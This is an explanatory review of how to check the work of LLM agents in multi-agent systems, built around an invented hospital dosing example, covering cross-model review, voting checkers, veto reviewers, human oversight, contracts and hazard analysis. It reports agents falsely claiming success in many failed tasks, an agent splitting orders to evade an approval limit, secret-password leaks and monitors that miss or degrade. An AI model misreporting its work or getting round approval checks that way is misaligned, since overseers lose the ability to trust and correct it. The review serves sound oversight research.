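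Having a model review its own work in a new conversation does not always help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work, each with five planted errors. Its score, which was reduced for both missed errors and false alarms, was 28.6 out of 100 in a new conversation and 27.1 in the original, a difference that chance could explain. Asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7.

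Hiding the agent's answer as well as its reasoning does not solve the problem either. When Jin and colleagues had models answer a question again without seeing their first wrong answer, 79.0 per cent of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier text but not the faults in the model itself.

### A different model

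Models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. Jin and colleagues gave each of six models the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the checker's own.

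Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of changing models with a quantity called *verifier gain*:

- verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the first row of the hospital's table, 97.3 per cent of accepted orders are right, compared with 80 per cent of all orders, a gain of 17.3 percentage points. Across the 37 models, the gain was smallest when models checked their own work, larger when they checked others from the same family, and usually largest when they checked other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own mistakes. This may be because strong reasoning models already check their work while they answer, leaving fewer mistakes for a second check to find. Qwen3 checked its work this way in 96 per cent of its answers.

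Changing the name on the model is not enough if the two models think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than chance would predict. In its simplest form:

- similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they match on 91 per cent, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it.

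Nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. More similar models still received higher scores after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These models date from 2024, but the accurate models in the leaderboard study described earlier also tended to share wrong answers.

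In Song's experiment, two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, found 42.7 per cent of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored slightly lower than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work.

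Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed more of the same errors than they would have by chance. Claude alone found 37 per cent of the errors and GPT-5.4 alone found 43 per cent. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have found 64 per cent, but they found 56.7 per cent. Even that figure comes from one of the better combinations of runs, and other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7 per cent. Song could not check Claude's reviews against the raw output, and nobody audited the program that matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

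### Different evidence

Giving a checker better evidence can help more than using a better model. Mohammadi simulated a customer-service desk and inserted a single fault into each of 300 runs. Some faults, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

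When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of this kind and none of the 100 faultless runs. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and faultless runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. Even the step-by-step checker missed most of the invented promises Mohammadi inserted into the final replies. It flagged one of the four promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases.

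Wang and colleagues likewise found that showing a checker 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points.

A checker can also get more from the same evidence by asking a narrower question. Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing the first answer.
2. It turns the disagreement between the two answers into a small question about the image.
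3. A fresh copy answers that question without seeing either answer.
4. The checker keeps the first answer only if this observation supports it.

The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower with the method than with the best alternative that hid the first answer. For the hospital's order, a checker would ask "What unit follows the weight in the record?" instead of "Is 770 milligrams right?"

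### Access to tools

*AJ-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for checkers that investigate the results of an agent's work themselves. Such a checker could query an airline's database to confirm a refund rather than judge whether a message about it sounds convincing.

Advani provides indirect evidence that such access matters. In airline and retail tasks, agents falsely reported success in 45 to 48 per cent of their failures. In telephone-support tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check the result, the figure was 3 per cent. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's check may not explain the whole gap. A checker that uses tools may also accept a corrupted result as readily as the agents in earlier experiments did.

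### Who acts on the verdict?

Checking an answer helps only if the agent acts on the verdict. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether twelve models could recognise a wrong answer and whether they would use it. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them, once those answers were presented as outside evidence. Models also adopted errors more readily if they were likely to make the same errors themselves.

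When a checker objects to an order, the hospital should therefore have conventional software hold the order until the checker accepts a corrected version or a person decides. It should not trust the order agent to respond to the objection.

### Repeated checking with regeneration

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, combine several checks with a fresh attempt after each rejection:

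1. A model produces an output.
2. Each of n checkers accepts or rejects it without seeing the other votes.
3. If at least k checkers accept, the system releases the output.
4. Otherwise, the model produces a new output and the checkers vote again.

If each checker accepts a particular output with probability a, the chance that the output gets through is:

- P(a) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

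C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. If a share b of outputs is bad, and checkers accept bad ones with probability a_bad and good ones with probability a_good, the share of released outputs that are bad is:

- b × P(a_bad) / (b × P(a_bad) + (1 − b) × P(a_good))

Watts and Sokol ran two tests with six checkers and older OpenAI models. In one, a user pressed the model to change its answer to a mathematics problem. The model gave a wrong answer 62 per cent of the time without checkers and 15.6 per cent with them, at 6.6 times the cost. In the other, a customer-service agent had a secret password, which it revealed in about 15 per cent of its drafts and in 3.2 per cent of the replies that the checkers approved. The rate in an initial sample was 22 per cent, but the drafts are a fairer comparison because they come from the same test as the approved replies. Both tests had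 an objective truth to compare with, the known answer in the first and the password in the second.

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions of 15.5 and 2.2 per cent match the formula only for a threshold of three, so the tests probably used three. A threshold of four would give 3.7 and 0.35 per cent.

The formula treats the checkers' votes on a given output as independent. That is reasonable for copies that choose their words at random, but some bad outputs are harder to spot than others, and most of the copies can miss them. In the password test, 19 per cent of the leaking drafts got through, whereas the formula would give about 8 per cent if every leak had been equally easy to spot.

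Watts and Sokol also calculate that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. This extrapolation holds only if the most convincing output of all is safe, which they acknowledge nobody can guarantee. For example, if each checker accepts a right order 80 per cent of the time and one particular wrong order 90 per cent of the time, requiring nine approvals out of ten would let through 38 per cent of the right orders and 74 per cent of the wrong ones. Extra checks would then make the wrong order more likely to be chosen over a right one.

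### Reviewers with a veto

A different design lets specialist reviewers stop an output. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis with more than 50 kinds of agent. A planner sets the acceptance criteria, and the user approves the plan before other agents carry it out. Separate reviewers then examine the code, the charts and the final output. The reviewers use models from different suppliers than the agents they check, and any one of them can send the work back.

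In 522 sessions with customers, reviewers sent work back in 392. Code and chart reviewers resolved 344 of these, and the final reviewer resolved seven more. Users rejected the results of the remaining 41, or 7.9 per cent of all sessions. The company reports this as a fall in the error rate from 75 to 7.9 per cent.

That claim assumes that every rejection by a reviewer caught a real error and that every result a user accepted was correct. The company did not measure false alarms, so reviewers may have rejected good work in some of the 392 sessions. Users may also have accepted wrong figures without noticing.

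The company's calculation multiplies 392/522 by 48/392 and 41/48, which gives 41/522, or 7.9 per cent. The company says the calculation assumes that the layers of review fail independently, and notes that the result matches the observed rate. The match is not evidence of independence, because the fractions cancel to 41/522 however closely the reviewers' failures are related. The final reviewer caught only seven of the 48 bad results that reached it, which suggests that the errors the earlier reviewers missed were hard for it too.

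A smaller test used a set of invoices with a known $40 discrepancy. A single agent found it in six of ten attempts and the team found it in 18 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. When the company asked a single agent to verify five correct answers, the agent changed three of them to wrong ones. In the customer sessions that needed rework, the repeated attempts made up 38.6 per cent of the computing charges.

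### People as checkers

A person can supply information that no model has, such as what a patient said that morning. But people also miss errors, and HSE's planning figure allows for one failure in ten demands.

People also disagree when they check an agent's work. Wang and colleagues' human labellers gave the same verdict on a phone agent's run 88.4 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely on good and bad runs, each labeller would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. That is somewhat better than the best model, but the labellers were students who could replay every step and did not have to work while patients waited.

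Volume makes careful review harder. A doctor who spent three minutes on each of the hospital's 200 daily orders would need ten hours. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with assurance cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up checking mainly how it is presented. They also usually know less about the system than its developers do. Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers. The models gave useful comments but sometimes invented problems or wrote remarks too general to act on, so people still had to correct the reviews.

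The hospital could save time by sending the doctor only the orders that a model checker rejects. If 2 per cent of orders were wrong, the checker in the table would reject about 23 a day, of which about four would be wrong. If only one order in 1,000 was wrong, it would still reject about 20 a day, nearly all of them false alarms, and the doctor might come to dismiss them by habit. The doctor would also never see the wrong orders that the checker accepted.

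The opposite danger is trusting the agents' work too much. A doctor who reads only the finished order, which no longer shows the patient's weight, is in the same position as Mohammadi's checker, which saw only the reply. To notice a misread weight, the doctor needs the original record and enough time to form an opinion before seeing the agents' answer.

This is a practical reason for EASA's warning that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that cooperates with one, and a person could be "in the loop" in both cases but have very different chances of noticing an error. To measure those chances, the hospital could plant known errors among the orders, as Song did with the models, and stop any that the doctor missed from reaching the pharmacy.

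## What does checking every agent leave uncovered, and what does it cost?

A group of agents can cause harm even if every output passes its check, because two outputs can each be right and still be dangerous together. Designers can prevent some of these combinations by checking agents against contracts, which state what each agent may assume and must guarantee, but someone has to foresee the danger first. Checks also cost money, take time, and reject some good work, so the safer design sometimes has fewer agents.

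### Two correct orders

Suppose the invented hospital runs one chain of agents for pain and another for infections, and a patient has pain and a fever after an operation. At nine o'clock, both chains read the patient's record, which lists no other drugs. The pain chain orders 1 gram of paracetamol four times a day. The infection chain orders the same for the fever. The usual maximum for an adult is 4 grams a day, so each order passes its check. Together they would give the patient 8 grams a day, which can cause severe liver damage.

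Checking either order more carefully would not help, because neither contains a mistake. The hospital needs a check that adds up all the patient's orders, including those that have not yet reached the record.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If a forbidden outcome requires one capability from each of two agents, neither agent can reach it alone but the pair can. The paper concludes that validating components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, however good the components are. This is true of checks that ignore the combination, but it does not rule out component checks designed with the combination in mind, such as a limit of 2 grams a day for each chain.

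### How groups under one organisation fail

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, studied groups of agents that a single organisation configures and controls. In its 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six ways such groups fail, each with an invented example. The last column of the table covers whether a separate check on each agent's output would help.

| Failure | Example | Would separate checks catch it? |
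|---|---|---|
| An error cascades | A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as 105K, and other agents buy materials and book lorries to match | Yes, at the first agent |
| Agents misunderstand each other | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable". Another agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout | Only by comparing the announcement with the state of the grid |
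| Similar models share a weakness | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss a new scheme | Only if the checker does not share the weakness |
| Agents conform | A planning panel adopts the first agent's preference for social-media advertising | Probably not, because each contribution is plausible |
| Agents misjudge what others will do | One agent orders extra stock for a craze while another raises the price by 250 per cent, which kills demand | Only by comparing the two decisions |
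| Agents' goals conflict | A stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999 to avoid a cash agent's approval limit | Not by checking the size of each order |

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real failures, but they argue that common control does not remove these risks and can concentrate some of them. For example, choosing one model for a whole organisation simplifies testing but exposes every agent to the same flaw.

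*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that groups of agents broke substantially more safety rules than single agents did, mainly when they passed on information or used shared resources. Part of the increase arises because some of the rules on sharing information apply only to groups. In most of the information violations, an agent revealed something sensitive rather than writing to the wrong recipient. A check on each message could catch many of these leaks, so the result is only partly evidence against checking each agent separately.

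Rejecting an output may not end its influence either, as the copying of rejected cheats in Vaid's experiments showed.

### Looking for hazards in the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, has long argued that safety engineers concentrate too much on broken parts. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem in which designers must stop people, machines and their surroundings from interacting in ways that break a safety constraint. *STAMP Intro2019* (2019), a set of slides on this approach, describes rental cars with a feature that disabled them if they moved while switched off. The feature worked correctly on a moving ferry, so nobody could drive the cars off in port.

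Leveson's *STPA Handbook* teaches a method for finding such hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to:

- leave it out
- give it
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long

Someone who asks when a correct paracetamol order would be dangerous will fairly quickly think of a patient who is already getting paracetamol from another chain.

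The analysis should also cover the checkers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI tools that assist with safety analysis, including their validators, voting software and on-call engineer. One hazard it finds is a report being released with unresolved validation errors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) warns that input filters, output monitors and other safeguards may interact in ways that separate analyses would miss.

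The method's results depend on what the analysts think of, and it does not produce a failure rate to compare with a safety target. Leveson, its inventor, says scientific comparisons with older methods are only beginning.

### Contracts between agents

Defenders of component checks can reply that the checks should account for the other components. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what an agent may rely on and what it must then ensure. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a refund agent may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and must guarantee that its refunds stay within the authorised limit.

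In the hospital, each chain could guarantee to order at most 2 grams of paracetamol a day, assuming the other does the same. If both keep their contracts and the patient gets no other paracetamol, the daily total cannot exceed 4 grams.

Although each chain relies on the other, this reasoning can be sound rather than circular if each agent must keep its guarantee for as long as the others have kept theirs so far. The first violation would then have to come from an agent whose assumptions still held, which its own contract rules out. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning for agents that learn from rewards.

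Language-model agents keep contracts only with some probability. Suppose the pain chain keeps its limit for 99 per cent of patients and the infection chain for 98 per cent. The share of patients for whom both keep their limits depends on how the failures overlap:

- no overlap: 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 97%
- independent failures: 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02%
- greatest possible overlap: 98%

Overlapping failures help slightly here because they affect fewer patients, although they would weaken a vote. The exact share of patients for whom both limits hold is the probability that the first chain keeps its contract, multiplied by the probability that the second does *given that the first did*. If those probabilities are 99 and 98.5 per cent, the share is 0.99 × 0.985, or about 97.5 per cent. The share of patients with a safe total may be higher, since a chain that orders 2.5 grams does no harm if the other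 orders 1 gram.

The worst-case failure rate rises quickly as a group grows. If 20 agents each break their contract 1 per cent of the time, all 20 contracts might hold only 80 per cent of the time. If we don't know how failures overlap, we can guarantee that the group fails no more than once in 10,000 cases only if each agent breaks its contract no more than once in 200,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 600,000 trials of each agent without a failure. Having a simple program block any order above the limit would be much easier.

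Fixed limits are also too strict for a patient who is in pain but has no fever, because that patient could safely take 4 grams. A better program would keep a running total for each patient and approve orders one at a time. It would then reject the infection chain's order because the pain chain had already used the day's allowance.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how to combine contracts to build a module's guarantees from those of its parts, and how to trace which proofs depend on a condition that has changed, such as a payment provider's access policy. But Dantas and colleagues found no general method for verifying groups of agents in arbitrary arrangements. Some failures, such as collusion, are not properties of any one agent.

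### Three layers, and what they leave unsolved

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that even a single agent needs a chain of three contracts, because different safety checks need information that becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms.

| Layer | When it checks | Example | Assumed success |
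|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours | 95% |
| Operational | Once sensors show the current conditions | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way | 90% |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor | 92% |

For the hospital, the equivalents might be a check of the order, a check of the patient's condition at the bedside and a limit inside the infusion pump.

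These three figures alone imply that the chance of all the layers succeeding is at least 77 per cent (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2). If filtering out bad plans early raises the later layers' success rates to 94 and 96 per cent, the chance is 85.7 per cent (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96). If the operational layer's success rate fell to 75 per cent, the minimum would be 62 per cent, and even raising both other layers to 99 per cent would bring it back only to 73 per cent.

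The paper's numbers are illustrative, not measured, and some are inconsistent. Another exact formula in the paper gives 82.6 per cent for the same quantity. The paper presents a third formula as a minimum, but it gives 83.0 per cent, which cannot be a minimum because it is higher than 82.6 per cent.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods do not directly apply to the success rates, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. Ordinary contracts also provide no guarantee once an assumption fails, even slightly. The researchers would like guarantees to weaken gradually instead, but nobody has a suitable measure of how much two plans differ in meaning.

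The framework also covers only one agent. Its user layer checks whether a person authorised the request, but not whether messages from other agents are true or properly authorised. The researchers propose another layer that would trace each instruction back to a verified person. In the hospital, this layer would not stop the record agent from passing on "154" without a unit, because the instruction to summarise the record was genuine.

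### A wrong specification

A checker offers no protection if it enforces the same wrong requirement the agent follows. If the hospital's guideline omits a lower dose for patients with failing kidneys, the dose agent will propose an overdose and the checker will approve it. Leveson says that most software-related losses today come from errors in requirements, such as wrong assumptions about the equipment or conditions nobody planned for.

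Adding agents or checkers that use the same guideline does not help find faults in it. Similarly, the coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment repeatedly had trouble with the same parts of a specification. Someone has to question the guideline, ideally a specialist who did not write it and who starts from the ways patients come to harm.

### Checkers that degrade

A checker that relies on machine learning can lose accuracy when conditions change, just as agents do. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that read a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. The classifiers first scored between 0.85 and 0.90, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but fell to 0.50 after a small shift in the embeddings. A shift less than half that size did little damage, so a hospital that kept its classifier after the maker updated the underlying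 model might get no gradual warning. These scores don't show how often real updates cause shifts this large.

In a competition described in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a trained classifier scored 0.834 out of 1 in validation but 0.448 on test data from different conditions. The entrants scored higher, about 0.64, by splitting the task into two narrower questions. A language model judged whether the user's request was harmful, and a conventional program searched the agent's output for more than 100 patterns of refusal.

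Developers can also monitor the checker. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use a classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong. Their method corrects doubtful verdicts and uses the same estimates to detect changing conditions without new labels. It improved all six combinations of classifier and dataset they tested, and in the best case caught 81 per cent of the unsafe content the classifier had missed. But the method is also a learned component, so it could degrade as well.

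The dose program has a simpler defence, which is to refuse to approve an order if it cannot find a weight and a unit in the expected format. This makes a change in the records visible, but it also blocks more orders.

### Blocked and missing actions

Blocking an action can be dangerous. *UMich Aero Lecture* describes an Airbus A320 accident in Warsaw. The aircraft's software blocked reverse thrust in flight, which is a sensible rule. But the aircraft skidded on a film of water after landing, and partly because of this, the software treated it as still airborne. The pilots could not use reverse thrust to slow down, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

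A check on outputs also misses an agent's failure to act. If the hospital's treatment agent never proposes an antibiotic, the downstream checks have nothing to reject. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which covers 580 scenarios, leaving out required tool calls accounted for 52 to 57 per cent of the stronger models' failures.

Contracts can cover omissions by creating obligations, such as "every diagnosis of a serious infection leads to an order". Each obligation needs a deadline, because a monitor cannot detect during a run that an agent has failed to meet an obligation to act "eventually". With a one-hour limit, the monitor could alert a doctor if the hour passed without an order, but it would still miss an infection that nobody had diagnosed.

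### Money, delay and rejected work

Several studies measured the overhead of extra agents or checks. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), the customer-service study mentioned earlier, added planning and verification to simpler agents, and *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) added checks to coding agents. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a group of agents with a single agent. Kim and colleagues counted turns in coordinated teams.

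| Change | Measured cost, relative to the simpler system |
|---|---|
| Planning and verification for customer-service agents | 1.6 to 2.2 times the model calls, 2.0 to 2.8 times the text |
| A group instead of one agent for health check-ups | 1.7 times the calls, 1.3 times the delay, twice the money |
| Checks on 4 per cent of a coding agent's steps | 1.3 times the money |
| Coordinated teams instead of one agent | 3.6 to 6.2 times the turns |

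Checking every agent can add little expense. In the health system, it raised the cost of a question from about one cent to two and the delay from 14.7 to 19.2 seconds. Those increases would hardly matter in a hospital, but a drone might hit something during the extra 4.5 seconds. The worst cases cost far more than the average because an agent can go through many rounds of rejection and revision.

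Checking less often saves money but can make a system act later and less often. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) lets a model act only while past checks show that its error rate is below a set limit. When the software checked a tenth of the answers instead of all of them, the system needed about ten times as many rounds before it could first act. It then acted in 47 per cent of rounds instead of 93. Choosing which steps to check may work better than checking at fixed intervals. *SWE-VERIFIER*'s coding agents solved 76.6 per cent of their tasks with checks near the end of the work, on 4 per cent of steps, and 75.0 per cent with a check on every fifth step. The success rate was only slightly higher with the late checks, but there were far fewer of them.

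In a hospital, the larger drawback of checking is probably that it rejects good work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker of retail customer-service work rejected 83 of 137 bad results (61 per cent) and 16 of 92 good ones (17 per cent). It still let through 48 bad results that the agent had reported as complete, or 21 per cent of all runs. In a small test on airline work, it rejected 7 of 17 good results.

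Requiring an output to pass several checks multiplies such losses. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that if an attempt passes all its checks with probability s, an agent needs 1/s attempts on average to get one output accepted. Suppose each check independently rejects 10 per cent of good outputs. With four checks, s is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so even a reliable agent needs about 1.5 attempts. With 20 checks, it needs more than eight. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the number of checks run, but not the number of attempts.

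### When are fewer agents safer?

Removing an agent also removes its handovers and the misunderstandings they can cause. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of multi-agent group, using three model families and equal reasoning budgets. The single agents did as well or better, unless something sufficiently impaired their use of the information they were given. The tests used questions that require several facts, so the result may not apply to work that involves tools or dangerous actions.

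A group of agents can also be faster than a single model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that a group built on a small model was about as accurate as a much larger single model. The group answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 32.9 for the larger model, because each agent handled short inputs.

A conventional program is the better choice wherever it can do the job. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that check citations, found that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools. One conventional program performed about as well as the language models without calling one.

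The hospital could apply this to its own chain. If staff enter weights in fixed fields, one program can calculate the dose and fill in the order. Only the treatment agent would remain, and a doctor could review its choice. This design removes the handover where the unit was lost, instead of adding a check to catch the loss. One stronger model doing all four jobs would also remove the handovers, but the same fallible model would both do the arithmetic and choose the drug.

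Using several agents makes more sense when the work divides into parallel parts, when the records are too long for one agent, or when agents need different permissions. For example, an agent that reads messages from outside the hospital should not be able to send orders.

### Start with the system or with the components?

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue that responsibility belongs to the whole system throughout its life. They would have regulators set acceptance limits during design, experts build in uncertainty measures, evaluators test the system in real use, and people watch for new patterns of behaviour afterwards. Bellay and colleagues draw a similar lesson from human error. Retraining or blaming the person who made a mistake leaves the surrounding system unchanged, so they would also redesign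 what agents can see and do. They recommend restricted languages for inputs and outputs, and a step in which the agent considers the combined effects of its planned actions.

Afoud and Wu start with the components. They verify outputs with checks outside the agent, and software enforces the verdict so that the agent cannot ignore it. The system records each rejection by component and cause, which gives engineers a specific fault to repair. Such a check, like the dose program, can also stop a mistake whose cause nobody foresaw.

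The component-first approach is easier to put into practice. Hu and colleagues concede that verifying a whole system of language-model agents is impractical, because the interactions keep changing. But component checks cover only the requirements someone has specified for each component, and a designer who began with the components would have had no reason to limit either paracetamol order to 2 grams.

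The hospital should therefore start with the harms it wants to prevent and work out which of them a single output could cause. For those harms, it needs to check that output. For harms that arise from a combination of outputs, it needs a contract or a check at the point where the outputs meet, such as the pharmacy. If neither is feasible, the hospital should keep the agents from acting on the same patient at the same time.
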